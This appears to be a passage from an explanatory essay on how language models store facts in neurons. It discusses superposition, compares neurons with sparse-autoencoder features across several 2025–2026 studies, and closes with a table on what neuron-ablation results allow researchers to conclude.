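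The findings about entity cells and partial contributions could describe different stages of the same process. An early neuron might help identify the subject, later layers might add information about it, and attention heads might move some of that information to the last position. No study has shown this whole sequence at the level of neurons in one model, but it would explain why different methods find important neurons at different depths.

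The number of neurons involved may also depend on the kind of fact. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of relevant neurons varies from one relation to another, and that the set depends on which internal signal researchers use to find it. It also reports that shared subjects do not fully explain the overlap in neurons between relations. Because the number varies, a fixed cut-off, such as the 3,000 units that Liu and colleagues disabled for each relation, can be too small for one relation and too large for another.

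### Counting neurons and counting concepts

Using many neurons doesn't necessarily mean using many concepts. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations across the neurons. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, explains that this can happen when useful concepts are sparse, meaning each is relevant to only a small part of the training data.

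Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts:

| Concept | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's pattern. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative results leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the results for A and B drop to 0.5 each. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

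In this example, concept B involves two neurons, and neuron 1 takes part in all three concepts. In a larger network, a concept might be spread evenly over 1,000 neurons. The top ten would then account for 1% of the concept's contribution, and removing them would have little effect. A researcher who counted neurons would call the computation distributed, though it might be a single step involving one concept. Shilov and colleagues found a small group of neurons on only 10.3% of prompts, but the computation on the other prompts could still have involved few concepts.

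Counting neurons can also understate the number of parts in a computation, because one neuron may contribute to two concepts that both support the answer.

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts isn't proof of superposition, though. As the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, neurons can mix concepts even when the network has no more concepts than neurons. For example, one concept might raise the activations of two neurons by 1 each, while another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two patterns are perpendicular, so they can be separated without error.

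Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and results about one layer of an image model are only indirect evidence about how language models store facts.

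*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence by examining what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

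They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be distributed over many neurons and still be understood by examining them. Superposition would make this harder only if the individual neurons' contributions had no recognisable meaning.

### Neurons or learned features

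Many researchers have responded to superposition by replacing neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one concept.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared such features with neurons on factual prompts in two Gemma-2 models. Their results were approximately:

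| | Neurons | Features of the stream after a feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost, all selected units removed | 45% | 85% |
| Probability lost, one unit removed | 20% | 60% |
| Average interpretability score | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The interpretability score is the correlation between a unit's activations and another language model's predictions of them. Features were also more selective than neurons. The researchers chose five relations, such as a person's employer, and varied the share of prompts about them from 0% to 100%. The features for these relations became more active as that share rose. The neurons' activations changed less, and were clearly above zero even when none of the prompts were about the five relations.

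The comparison in the table is uneven because the residual stream after a feed-forward layer contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so removing one of its features can delete the contributions of many neurons and attention heads. Features of the feed-forward activations themselves give a fairer comparison. Removing them lowered the answer's probability by about 77%, still far more than the 45% for neurons.

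Part of the remaining gap may come from the way Chen and colleagues remove features. They convert the activations to features, set some to zero, and put the reconstructed activations back into the model, so any reconstruction error can also lower the answer's probability. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the compute (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). Running the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much of the 77% comes from this error.

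Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November by the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, and the rest usually had only a few.

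They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Using the description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado. In a harder test, they knocked out a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that they estimated could be reversed.

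The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues find that neurons respond to unrelated facts, but they include moderate and weak activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, and that these activations are the easiest to describe. A neuron can respond weakly to many subjects but have an important effect on only a few. The studies also use different models, so only a comparison within one model could settle whether this explains the disagreement.

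Other evidence is also mixed. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features when researchers use activations instead of output coordinates. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, the top principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) explained more than the top neurons and were easier for people to interpret.

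The Goodfire result doesn't show that predictions depend on only a few hundred neurons. For comparison, keeping 7.8% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B would leave about 27,000 active at each position. An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to rare facts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), points out that interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so results can depend heavily on which prompts researchers choose.

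Neurons have an advantage over features for counting important units, because they are part of the model and can be knocked out without any reconstruction. A list of important features may be shorter, but it is drawn from a larger pool. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used four times as many features as neurons. Each feature also combines activations from many neurons. Eight features and eight neurons are therefore not equally simple explanations, and a study that compares them should report how well each set works when only that set is kept.

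### What different results allow one to conclude

The table below assumes that researchers used suitable controls and removed the top set as a group. "Positive share" is the top set's share of the positive total. No combination of results in the table is enough to show that the neurons store the fact or that editing them would change it cleanly. Showing storage also requires tests with different wordings and with the subject's name absent, and showing that an edit is clean requires tests on related and unrelated facts.

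| Positive share | After removing the top set | When only the top set remains | Overlap across prompts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | answer survives | answer fails | any | Few neurons write the answer, but others can replace them. |
| small | answer fails, unrelated answers survive | answer fails | small | The answer needs these neurons, but much of its support comes from elsewhere. |
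| near zero | answers about one subject fail, others survive | answer fails | large for that subject, small for others | The neurons help the model identify or use the subject, as entity cells may do. |
| any | answers of one type fail, others survive | answer fails | large within that type | The neurons serve a type of answer, such as countries, and not one fact. |
| any | most answers and ordinary text fail | any | large for all prompts | The model needs these neurons in general. |
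| large | answer fails, unrelated answers survive | answer survives | large for rewordings, small for other facts | The computation is localised within the part of the model under test. |
| any | answer survives | answer survives | any | The set is sufficient but not necessary, so at least one other route exists. |
| small, even for large sets | loss grows gradually, unrelated answers survive | answer survives only with large sets | any | The computation is distributed over neurons, but may still involve few concepts. |
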